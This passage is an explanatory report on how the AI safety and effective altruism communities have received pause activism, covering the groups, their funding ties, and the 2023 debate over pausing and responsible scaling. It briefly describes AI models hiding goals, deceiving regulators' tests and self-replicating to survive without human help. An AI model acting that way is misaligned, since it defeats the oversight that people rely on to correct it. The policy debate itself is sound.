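# How the AI safety and effective altruism communities have received pause activism

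## The protest groups and the communities that judge them

Pause activism is protest, lobbying and public campaigning for a halt to the training of AI models more capable than today's. It became organised in 2023 and usually targets the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The activists most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). They think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that the companies may build one anyway.

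The protesters' fear was already familiar to the AI safety community, the researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of them had held it since the 2000s. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed it. But people in the community disagreed about the protests. Some joined them, others kept their distance and some opposed them openly.

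### A small world

Much of the AI safety community's money and staff comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not lessen the duty to save a life. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to analyse charities by their results. Effective altruists now work mainly on global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

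Rationalism is a related movement that formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Its main forum is LessWrong. It shares many members with effective altruism, and people in both movements tend to reason in probabilities. They will quote a p(doom), their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. Much of the argument over pause activism has taken place on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

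Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the main funder of both AI safety work and the newsletter Transformer, which published one of the more useful descriptions of the protest groups, *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, funds Transformer's publisher and is PauseAI's largest single funder. So some of the press coverage comes from a publication that shares funders with PauseAI and the AI safety community.

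The AI labs also have ties to these communities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of EA. But Karnofsky was once his roommate and later married his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with Dario, and the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, who was sentenced for fraud in 2024, was an early investor. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, was a speaker at the Effective Altruism Global conference in February 2025, where a protester jumped on stage and called him a murderer. Frontier labs also employ safety teams to study how to keep models under control, and they recruit many of these staff from the same forums and conferences.

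Many protesters come from the EA and AI safety communities themselves, including Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK. Miller is also an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the speakers at a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the participants in a 2026 march in San Francisco were "about half from our conspiracy".

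A protester outside a lab may therefore know the staff inside, and these friendships have become a matter of dispute, which is a problem few protest movements have. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quoted Elmore: "It's wrong to have friends who have a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity."

### Who the groups are

Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The charter of PauseAI Global (2026), the international body, describes a federation of local groups and chapters. They want to halt development of the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist, and they say explicitly that they do not want a permanent stop. The operation is small,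 and two of its staff, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 across more than 15 countries.

PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI Global, as Elmore told EA donors when she asked for their support in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. It builds a grassroots movement and lobbies lawmakers directly. In 2026 PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, saying that attacks on people's character conflict with its own commitment to nonviolence. Elmore's statements are therefore weak evidence of what the international group thinks, though outsiders often mistake the two groups for one.

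Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, founded Stop AI (also written StopAI) in 2024 after a disagreement over tactics. In an early proposal, Stop AI demanded a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI smarter than any person across all domains, and the destruction of existing general-purpose models at or above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its founders reasoned that no experiment could prove that such a system would stay safe, so there would never be a good time to end a temporary halt. The group says it removed both founders in 2025.

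Michaël Trazzi and a changing coalition organise Stop the AI Race, which has so far consisted mostly of marches in San Francisco. It asks the head of each frontier lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. Under this conditional pause, no company would have to stop alone. In September 2026 the organisers went further and called on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

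Pull the Plug is British and the newest of the four. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. The group's invitation to its *March Against The Machines* focused more on work, creativity and a livable future than on extinction.

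The sharpest contrast on law-breaking is between PauseAI and Stop AI. Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest pledges to stay nonviolent and obey all local, regional and national laws, and Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. In its proposal, Stop AI recommends breaking the law and argues that a small group could halt AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of company offices and data centres. It rules out violence in the same document, and its current leaders have repeated that. Stop the AI Race promises peaceful, nonviolent marches and tells people to bring their families and dogs. Pull the Plug is harder to place. Lurken comes from a movement that, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes, used civil disobedience to seek systemic change, but the group's first big event was a march it organised jointly with PauseAI.

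### The inside game and the outside game

People who play the inside game seek change by, for example, joining a lab's safety team, briefing ministers, or writing standards at a think tank. People who play the outside game put public pressure on companies and governments. The AI safety community has traditionally preferred the inside game. According to UnHerd, people in the community were also cautious about campaigning because they worried about whether they would be taken seriously.

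The outside game rests on a claim about politicians' incentives. Da Rui and Fournes describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing because none of her voters has ever written to her about it. If she had been receiving letters for months, she would be politically able to act on the same briefing. They say that an actual member, Saskia Bricmont, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them and needed more public support. In their view, a protest shows how many people care and how much, and protesters can leave the technical case to experts.

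A group that lobbies politicians instead of protesting may still be critical of the labs or the community's funders. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, holds no demonstrations and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. Its published plan includes more than 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy, one of those funders.

Two terms from the study of politics come up often in these arguments. The Overton window is the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as open to discussion at a given time, and activists often say they are trying to widen it to include a pause. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's more extreme wing does to its moderate wing. Disruptive protests may make moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, or they may discredit the moderates by association.

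The inside game also has a way to slow down, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). This is a company's written rule on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If the model has such an ability, the company must put matching safeguards in place, such as tighter security against theft of the model. Under a strict policy, a company that cannot do so must hold back or stop. This is a conditional pause, but the company can change its own policy. Anthropic did so in February 2026, removing its commitment to pause. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, gave that removal as the background to the march he held in March 2026 from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and xAI's.

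### Four attitudes that people confuse

A statement such as "the AI safety community is against PauseAI" could mean several things. It helps to keep apart four attitudes, each of which a person can hold without the others:

1. Thinking a pause desirable. This is a view about policy: the world would be safer if the labs stopped for a while.
2. Thinking a pause achievable. This is a forecast about whether governments or companies would agree to stop, in time, and whether anyone could check that they had.
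3. Supporting an organisation that campaigns for a pause, with money, time or one's name. Here the organisation's people and methods matter as much as its aim.
4. Joining a protest. This depends on the demand of the day, on who else is marching, and on what it might cost the person at work.

Whether a pause is desirable depends on who would pause. Da Rui and Fournes, who campaign for an international treaty, agree with their critics that a pause by one company or country alone is not a long-term solution.

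Many people would welcome a pause but think it is unachievable. Da Rui and Fournes treat this as a separate objection from doubts about whether public opinion matters or whether a mass movement would drift. They reply that the belief is self-fulfilling, because people who are sure that nobody can stop the race do not try. Others support public pressure without being convinced that a pause is the right policy. The EA Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* discusses the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. It argues that if even this bill met such resistance, the community should push for a pause to be seriously considered, whether or not it is the policy finally chosen.

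The confusion appears in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, where an argument about manners turned into one about policy. One participant defended protesters who had chanted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was reckless, and suspected that the person complaining about the chants simply did not want PauseAI to succeed. That person replied that they were unsure whether pausing AI was a good idea at all.

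People's views of an organisation can also differ from their views of its goal. One commenter on the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US had hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch only because of Elmore's hostile style, which the commenter had assumed the whole movement shared.

People join the marches for different reasons. The writer Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined the San Francisco march of July 2026 because its single demand was one that the companies could conceivably meet. He wrote that he would not have joined a march whose theme was that AI is bad. Transformer reported that the London march of February 2026 included illustrators angry about the use of their work, people worried about data centres' water use, and a computing graduate who doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic. The size of a crowd is therefore a poor measure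 of support for a pause. A refusal to fund PauseAI is also weak evidence that the funder opposes a pause.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter that calls for a pause.
- **May 2023:** Meindertsma founds PauseAI, and the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
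- **June 2025:** PauseAI holds its largest protest to that date, outside Google DeepMind's London office.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute releases a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **November 2025:** OpenAI tells staff to shelter in place after callers report that Kirchner has threatened to kill people at its offices.
- **February and March 2026:** Anthropic drops its pause commitment; about 300 people march in London; Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco.
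- **April 2026:** An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home, and PauseAI and Stop AI condemn the attack.
- **July 2026:** Stop the AI Race marches again, with 13 groups on Trazzi's count.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quits Anthropic with a public warning, and days later Amodei publishes an essay in favour of a slowdown.

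## The case for protest that activists put to their own community

When Elmore wrote for the EA Forum's debate week on an AI pause in September 2023, many of the forum's readers already thought that AI might kill everyone, but she had to convince them that the public was worth talking to. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview from early 2024, she said that she had known the arguments about AI risk for ten years through effective altruism without working on them. That changed in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter and several polls showing strong public support for regulation. She wanted a global pause that would last until it was safe to proceed.

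### Elmore's premises

Elmore's first premise was that advocacy sometimes works. She cited US campaigns against slavery and drunk driving and for women's suffrage and Prohibition, but conceded that it is hard to prove what causes social change. All of these campaigns succeeded, so they don't show how often campaigns fail. Elmore relied on the expected-value reasoning her readers use, arguing that the stakes were so high, and so few people were doing this work, that even a small chance of changing the outcome would justify it. That follows only if protest is less likely to do harm than good, which her examples don't show.

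Elmore also thought the public was ready. AI safety people had long avoided addressing the public for fear of sounding mad, and she believed ChatGPT had removed that fear's basis. In an August 2023 poll, 76% of American adults said they worried about extinction from machine intelligence, and polls on a pause itself found between 51% and 61% in favour. One reader objected that almost half of American adults also tell pollsters they would ban factory farming. Politicians care whether voters rank an issue highly when they vote. Elmore's argument survives this objection because campaigns exist to raise an issue's priority, but the polls then show potential support for a campaign rather than an existing group of voters who prioritise the issue.

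Activists argued that public support would make it somewhat easier for politicians to resist the industry's lobbyists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose staff tested the labs' models for dangerous abilities, would worry less about losing access, because companies under pressure would want its approval. Even the slowness of government would help, by delaying AI development. Elmore cited an estimate that American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, which would be a valuable delay to people who feared a catastrophe within five years.

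Elmore thought the existing approach was failing anyway. The companies did not need the community and had little reason to do what it wanted, so helping them would mostly not earn people the influence they hoped for. If AI safety people stayed out of public debate, the industry would explain AI to voters instead, and voters who had come to rely on AI would be harder to win over later. Protest was also cheap and took few people away from research; Elmore herself had not worked on AI safety before.

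Finally, she defended the demand itself. She argued that "Align AI" takes too long to explain and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but "Pause AI" is hard to misread in a harmful way. A pause also looked enforceable, because few companies could train frontier models and most of them bought their chips from Nvidia. She admitted that the slogan could become partisan: if Donald Trump adopted it, his opponents would immediately reject it. She also admitted that algorithms might keep improving while a pause limited computing power, so that the next big training run produced a sudden jump in ability. On balance, she thought a pause was worth it. A reader who was pleased with how politicians were then treating AI risk called her discussion of partisanship cursory, which seems fair. Her main remedy was a broad coalition, and she expected AI to become partisan whatever activists did.

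### The precedent from animal advocacy

Elmore had worked on animal welfare before AI, and her best argument comes from that field, where effective altruists had long funded and praised pressure on companies. She credited corporate campaigns and two ballot measures, in Massachusetts and California, with a huge share of what EA had achieved.

Several people told Elmore that instead of protests they wanted "a Humane League for AI", referring to a charity known for getting food companies to adopt welfare reforms. Elmore pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also works in a field where a more radical group, such as Direct Action Everywhere, might break into farms at night, take animals out and film the conditions if nobody else exposes them. Food companies make voluntary commitments when the alternative is worse for them. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to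 conventional meat, could celebrate an investment by Tyson Foods in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Elmore rarely heard animal advocates worry that the radicals would make the moderates lose their access.

AI safety had only the inside half, Elmore thought, because the old fear of sounding mad had outlived its cause.

The comparison is good but imperfect. A food company can give its hens more space and still sell eggs, but a lab that pauses gives up what it is racing to build. Such pressure is therefore more likely to win minor concessions, such as outside testing, than a halt. The social setting also differs. Elmore asked her interviewer to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating each other. Animal charities do not send their best graduates to work at Tyson, so they have less to lose when activists protest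 against it.

Even the evidence from animal advocacy was disputed. One commenter had met people who stopped listening to arguments for animal welfare because vegans had sworn at them, and guessed that PETA, a deliberately provocative animal rights group, did more harm than good. Elmore replied that people think they hate PETA while moving towards its views, and that moderates then get the credit. Neither had a measurement of PETA's effect. Elmore did agree that AI activists should start with friendly tactics.

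### How a demand for a pause could help without a pause

Many of Elmore's readers thought a pause was unachievable, and for them the case for protest rested mostly on shifting the Overton window. If compulsory safety testing is the most radical proposal in a debate, it looks extreme, and companies bargain down from it. But if a visible group is demanding a halt, testing becomes a middle position that legislators can vote for as a compromise, and companies may volunteer some of it to improve their image.

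She described a second effect, on what people treat as normal. Each restriction feels like a loss if everyone assumes that development will continue. If the starting point is instead that nobody builds AGI until someone has shown it to be safe, permission to train a larger model becomes a concession to the company, and the burden of proof moves from the people who are worried to the developers.

The slogan's simplicity matters because activists do not write laws, and Elmore expected legislators to garble whatever they were given. If that happened, a pause would still slow AI development, but a complicated plan for aligning AI might speed up dangerous work.

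Calling for a halt can also hurt more moderate proposals, such as a testing rule. If lawmakers see the two as rival proposals, the halt makes the rule look mild. But if they see both as one camp's programme, an opponent can present the testing rule as the first step towards a halt and quote its supporters' placards as proof. Elmore's examples came from other movements, which was hard to avoid in 2023, when there had been almost no AI protests to study.

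She denied that protest needed a mass movement before it could work. Everything she had organised had started small and grown, she told The Inside View, and she did not understand people who thought one poorly attended event would end a campaign. Her first protest, against Meta's open release of its language models, drew 25 people and almost more press interest than she could handle. Her second was part of a larger effort, one of seven protests around the world before the British government's AI summit, but it got less coverage than she had expected. She suspected that reporters wanted a clear opponent.

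Others wanted to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Elmore replied that movements that seem to start overnight usually have organisers and a network already in place, and that a warning shot might never come. She also objected to the idea of pausing at the last safe moment, since nobody knows when that is. A community post, *AI pause*, likewise argues against saying "at some point, but not yet". One argument for waiting that its author had heard, and found very questionable, was that the world has limited "pausing credit" and should save it for when it matters.

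### Protesting under uncertainty

Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma (2023) were much more hesitant in *The International PauseAI Protest*, an invitation to demonstrations in seven countries on 21 October. It consists mostly of questions. Seven are about a pause, including whether more capable models help safety research, whether freely released models would make a pause impossible, and what should end a pause. They answered only one of these confidently, saying that the risk on the current path is unacceptable. Six more are about protest, including whether it uses up political capital, whether a movement can keep high standards of evidence, and whether employers will discriminate against people who took part.

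They also separated the question of whether a pause would be good policy from whether people should campaign for one. Demanding a pause might do good by pushing companies to try harder on safety, even if the pause itself would be bad policy. Campaigning for a good pause could also do harm if it turned companies against anyone who talks about extinction. They ended with the line "What you cannot do is not decide", since everyone would either attend or stay at home.

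That is true, but it gives no reason to attend. Someone with twelve open questions could just as easily stay away, or join a protest with a different message. The organisers partly admitted this when they suggested that the protests might really be a way to communicate how severe the risk is, in which case another message might be better. It is uncomfortable to ask people who doubt a policy to hold a sign demanding it, particularly in a movement that puts so much weight on saying what one believes.

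By spring 2024 Miller sounded more certain. In *Why I'm doing PauseAI* he asked how anyone planned to stop GPT-6, two generations beyond OpenAI's best model at the time, and found that almost nobody was trying. He argued that the world needed a backup plan because few alignment researchers expected to have a robust solution by then, and that mass protest required no new ideas and nobody's permission. He also thought AI was an unusually easy target because hardly anyone outside the industry cares deeply whether a future AI system gets built, whereas climate protesters ask people to change how they live. His model was the American sugar lobby. After a congressman made one rude remark about sugar, he got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps or boxes for the industry and from mayors whose towns depended on it.

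The sugar story slightly weakens Miller's case, because those callers had jobs at stake and were already organised. The public mildly prefers a pause but has neither that motive nor that organisation. Miller answered that this would change once people saw AI threatening their own jobs, and that a small movement built now would be ready for them. He told AI researchers that they were wrong to leave protest to others, because the skill it needed was a willingness to do something weird, and each extra person made a large difference at protests this small.

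In the comments, he said he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits, and guessed that GPT-5's risk was about that high. Another reader calculated that this meant 800,000 expected deaths and called it wild.

A growing movement would also have to include people with other worries. Miller later said, before the joint march with Pull the Plug, that the vast majority of AI safety people favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet the actual partners.

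### The honesty argument

Elmore had mentioned in passing that it felt wrong to keep warnings from the public. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, the head of the AI startup Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour made this their whole case in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that people in AI safety kept telling them it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this wouldn't happen. These people therefore asked for something feasible and kept quiet about the rest so that they would be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, which they defined as hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things.

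The accusation got most of the attention, but it came with a more interesting claim, that experts who keep quiet about wanting a stop make it harder for others to ask for one. Suppose that many experts privately want a stop, but each asks only for testing because a stop sounds extreme. A politician then hears dozens of requests for testing and one or two for a stop, and reasonably concludes that experts reject a stop. The next expert who considers speaking up is even more isolated. Leahy and Gabe said this had happened to them. People kept telling them that they were a minority voice, and cited responsible scaling policies as evidence that there was an acceptable way to continue. If they are right, the people who call a stop infeasible are forecasting correctly, but they are also part of the reason it is infeasible.

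Their remedy was for everyone to speak out together. ARC and Open Philanthropy would announce that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that if it did not, there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the labs would then repeat the statement.

The evidence for how many people were hiding such a belief was mostly private conversations, but Leahy and Gabe singled out Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, for the "loudest silence". A commenter on their EA Forum version noticed that Christiano's own account appeared there the same day. He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some kinds of computer hardware would reduce the risk significantly. He also thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he was unsure whether a pause in the West alone would help. His view was close to the one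 Leahy and Gabe wanted to hear, but he had reasons for not campaigning on it.

Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams believed the proposed announcement, and feared that the new norm would make people suspect honest dissenters of dishonesty. On LessWrong, readers argued over Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank, who had answered "I don't know" when a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI. Some thought he was being evasive, while others thought it was a fair answer about timing. Even with the video, they could not agree whether he had hidden a belief, so nobody is likely to produce a reliable count of people who hide theirs.

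Some concealment does seem real. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in and around AI policy while evaluating grants, thought many of them say true things but leave out others that would hurt their credibility. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that this makes honesty harder for everyone else. But she disliked the talk of lying and cowardice, and since moving to Washington she had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government.

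The best reply concerned policy. One reader pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, so long as they do not deny wanting $20. Another thought that climate scientists had helped by saying that warming is dangerous, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. On this view, people should say how dangerous they think AI is, but they need not support a policy they expect governments to carry out badly. The worry about execution is serious. *We're Not Ready* describes the merits of various kinds of "partial pause" as much harder to judge, because cautious developers might stop while others race ahead.

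This reply works against a demand that everyone join PauseAI, but much less well against what Leahy and Gabe asked for, which was a public statement that a saner world would stop. Christiano's statement roughly meets that standard without endorsing any bill or protest. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether an audience will hear the "if". Seth Herd replied on LessWrong that people get few words when they speak in public, and he doubted that they should lead with these.

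*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), written by Nate Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later made a gentler version of the argument, without the accusation of lying. Soares claimed that listeners will treat the danger as an embarrassing belief if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious threat. This claim is easier to accept than the accusation, and it can be tested. At least one LessWrong moderator recognised the problem and wrote that messages urging caution had made them more guarded than they now wished.

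### Embarrassment and status

Some people who accept all of these arguments still do not want to be seen at a protest. Michael Dickens, who has reviewed AI policy groups to choose where to donate, supports PauseAI US and has defended it publicly, but he admitted that doing so makes him feel silly. Machine learning research and long policy reports feel high-status to him, while protests feel low-status. He suspected that a good number of others felt the same, but said this was not the only reason people hold back.

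Elmore similarly told The Inside View that people in tech see protest as something the political left does, and think a smart person would make enough money or make a back-room deal and never need to protest.

Status explains well why some people stay silent even though they want a pause and think a campaign might help. It may also explain some of the community's early choices. One of Elmore's readers wondered why people had taken more than ten years to seriously consider slowing AI down, and suspected a bias towards intellectually interesting research over tedious work on regulation. The reader acknowledged that there had also been good reasons, such as a complete lack of public support.

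Embarrassment about protesting does not explain why some people reject the policy and give reasons. It also does not explain Yudkowsky's position. He had publicly called for shutting AI development down and had already faced most of the social consequences, yet a LessWrong user complained that he still was not telling people to support PauseAI. Other people objected to specific proposals on PauseAI's website, such as requiring government approval to train models above a certain size, with one billion parameters as the example. One critic said he could train a model that small himself. Even if someone raised that objection because protests embarrass them, it would still need an answer.

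## The objection that a pause is the wrong policy

Some people in the AI safety community avoid protests because they disagree with the protesters' demands. They take the danger of AI seriously, but they think a pause would achieve little or make a catastrophe more likely.

### The AI Pause Debate

These critics made their case most fully in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the EA Forum, hosted a debate on the forum about pausing AI. The participants were activists, forecasters and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. Scott Alexander summarised the debate a month later in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He complained that most participants posted their position and then left the discussion, so the arguing happened in the comments, mainly under one post.

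The participants roughly agreed on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban new frontier models, for example any that took more computing power to train than GPT-4. They would enforce the ban by monitoring advanced chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. The participants disagreed about nearly everything else, including what "pause" meant. Alexander sorted their positions into five groups.

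| Position | What it asks for | Who argued for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months, or somewhat longer | Nobody | Chips keep improving and less careful rivals catch up |
| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead |
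| Regulatory pause | Development stops until a regulator can vet frontier models | David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk | A deceptive AI might pass the regulator's tests |
| Total stop | Nobody builds more capable AI, possibly for decades | Rob Bensinger of MIRI | Better chips and algorithms eventually let anyone train one |
| No pause | Development continues at its current rate | Nora Belrose, an AI researcher | Safety research has to keep up unaided |

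The empty row is odd, because the Future of Life Institute's open letter had requested a six-month pause and many of the participants had signed it. According to Alexander, the letter was a compromise that people signed to show support for something similar. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A longer simple pause creates a compute overhang, because chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models. When the pause ends, companies make the whole gain in one jump. Most participants thought a jump was more dangerous than gradual progress, which gives people time to find and fix faults.

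The surgical pause is meant to get the most safety out of a limited lead. Alexander reckoned that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right pause would last 1.9999 years. The case for a regulatory pause rests on a comparison with drug regulation, which keeps most bad medicines off the market but also delays good ones. Those delays are a serious drawback in medicine, but people might accept them for a technology that could kill everyone.

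Elmore told Alexander that he had relied too much on opponents for his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. She said protesters mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) might succeed or governments might prepare. If alignment proved impossible, people would at least stay alive. Manheim also concluded that many opponents were rejecting something supporters had not proposed. But he was hopeful, because Belrose had convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and evidence can settle disagreements about predictions.

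### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose (2023) drew the arguments with the post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She asked readers to judge the pause that real governments would probably adopt, which she expected to cover some Western countries and not restrict chip development.

She argued first that a pause would hurt alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail and correct it. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. With no general-purpose AI to study, researchers worked on theory, and in her view most of it was useless or misleading.

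Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of her examples of bad theory, had got some things right. The comparison also isn't quite fair to a pause, because researchers would still have GPT-4 during a pause, and they had nothing like it before 2020. The few alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to said GPT-4 was keeping them busy, but he wanted a proper survey.

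Belrose also warned of an overhang, in which computing power would keep getting cheaper during a pause and AI capabilities would jump when it ended. She noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Ending the pause gradually would soften the jump, but she doubted that politicians would carry out a careful schedule. Manheim replied that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove all limits. He wanted a halt to lead into permanent international regulation. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that the regulation would follow.

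Belrose's objection also rested on her optimism about alignment. Developers can inspect and alter every connection in an artificial neural network, which parents cannot do with a child's brain. She thought training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because training adjusts those connections to improve the model's score and such a plan would not improve it. Several commenters disagreed, and the discussion did not resolve the question. They thought a model with hidden goals would also learn to behave well while people had power over it, so good behaviour could not show whether a model had such goals.

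Belrose then described how AI work would shift to countries that had not paused. The least cautious researchers would move there or work remotely for labs there. Illegal labs in the paused countries would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to overtake the countries inside it, and as they caught up, the paused countries would come under pressure to restart in a hurry. In each case, the work would move towards people who care less about safety. Supporters mainly answer with export controls on chips, which would slow this shift but not prevent it.

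Belrose also opposed a global pause, though it would avoid that problem. She thought enforcing it would require something like a world government, and put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if the effort worked. She cited Matthew Barnett's contribution to the debate, which warned that a temporary pause might become indefinite. As chips became cheaper and better, governments would have to either give up the pause, releasing the overhang all at once, or police computing ever more strictly.

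Manheim pointed out that countries had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. Alexander thought the worry was silly, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign or enforce them. The anonymous lab researcher suggested that governments could also ban hardware and algorithm research, which would be much easier than running a global police state.

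Belrose's two objections, that a pause would probably fail and that success would be worse, are compatible, as she insisted. But her estimate of a 35% risk of permanent tyranny applies only if a global pause works and delivers its benefits. Someone who thinks a pause would remove a 20% risk of extinction might still reject it because of that risk of tyranny. The 35% figure therefore matters a great deal, but she offered it as a ballpark guess.

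### Conditional pauses and responsible scaling policies

The anonymous researcher agreed with Belrose that a blanket ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would probably be a mistake, but wanted a commitment to stop later. Regulators would test each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model could, for example, reliably complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with reliability set at 80%, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show the danger was under control.

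Pausing later gives safety researchers stronger models to study. It may also lead to a longer pause, because clearer evidence of danger should make governments more willing to keep it in place. More people will support a later pause, since it doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing, and few people object to the principle that companies shouldn't build very dangerous systems.

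An unconditional pause is easier to explain, harder to game, and less likely to come too late. The researcher accepted all this but still preferred a conditional pause, and thought a cautious threshold could make the risk of stopping too late tiny. This preference was also a reason not to protest, because the researcher guessed that a public campaign can convey only about five words, so a crowd would end up demanding an unconditional pause.

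In October 2023 the argument turned to responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company commits to pause under certain conditions. Supporters saw them as a pause that might actually happen and that legislators could later make compulsory. *We're Not Ready* presented RSPs as a compromise that people with different views of the risk could accept. Critics objected that companies were setting their own thresholds, and feared that politicians would treat the policies as a reason not to legislate.

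One critic on LessWrong proposed that every RSP and every detailed proposal for regulation should state that a good enough global pause would be better, if governments could achieve it. Another reader distinguished two reasons for refusing to endorse a pause. Some people thought a pause would be excellent but unlikely, while others thought governments would carry it out so badly that it would do harm. The activists were complaining about the first group's silence. Belrose and the anonymous researcher objected for the second reason.

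In principle, a company's policy could be both a first draft of a law and an excuse for not passing one. Until a law replaced the policy, the company could rewrite it, as Anthropic later did.

### The cost of delay

Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, has made a different objection, that if advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. In an earlier forum exchange, he said he would reject a five-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the delay cut the risk by something like 10 points. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), he wrote that a one-year delay that cut the risk by 10 points would be clearly worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would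 not.

The sum behind these judgements is simple. The arithmetic that follows is the report's own, not Barnett's, and it counts only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so a cut of 0.001 points saves 80,000 expected lives and a cut of 10 points saves 800 million. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. A delay costs only the share of those deaths that AI-driven medicine would eventually have prevented. The break-even point for a five-year delay is therefore:

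300 million × share prevented ÷ 8 billion = 3.75 percentage points × share prevented

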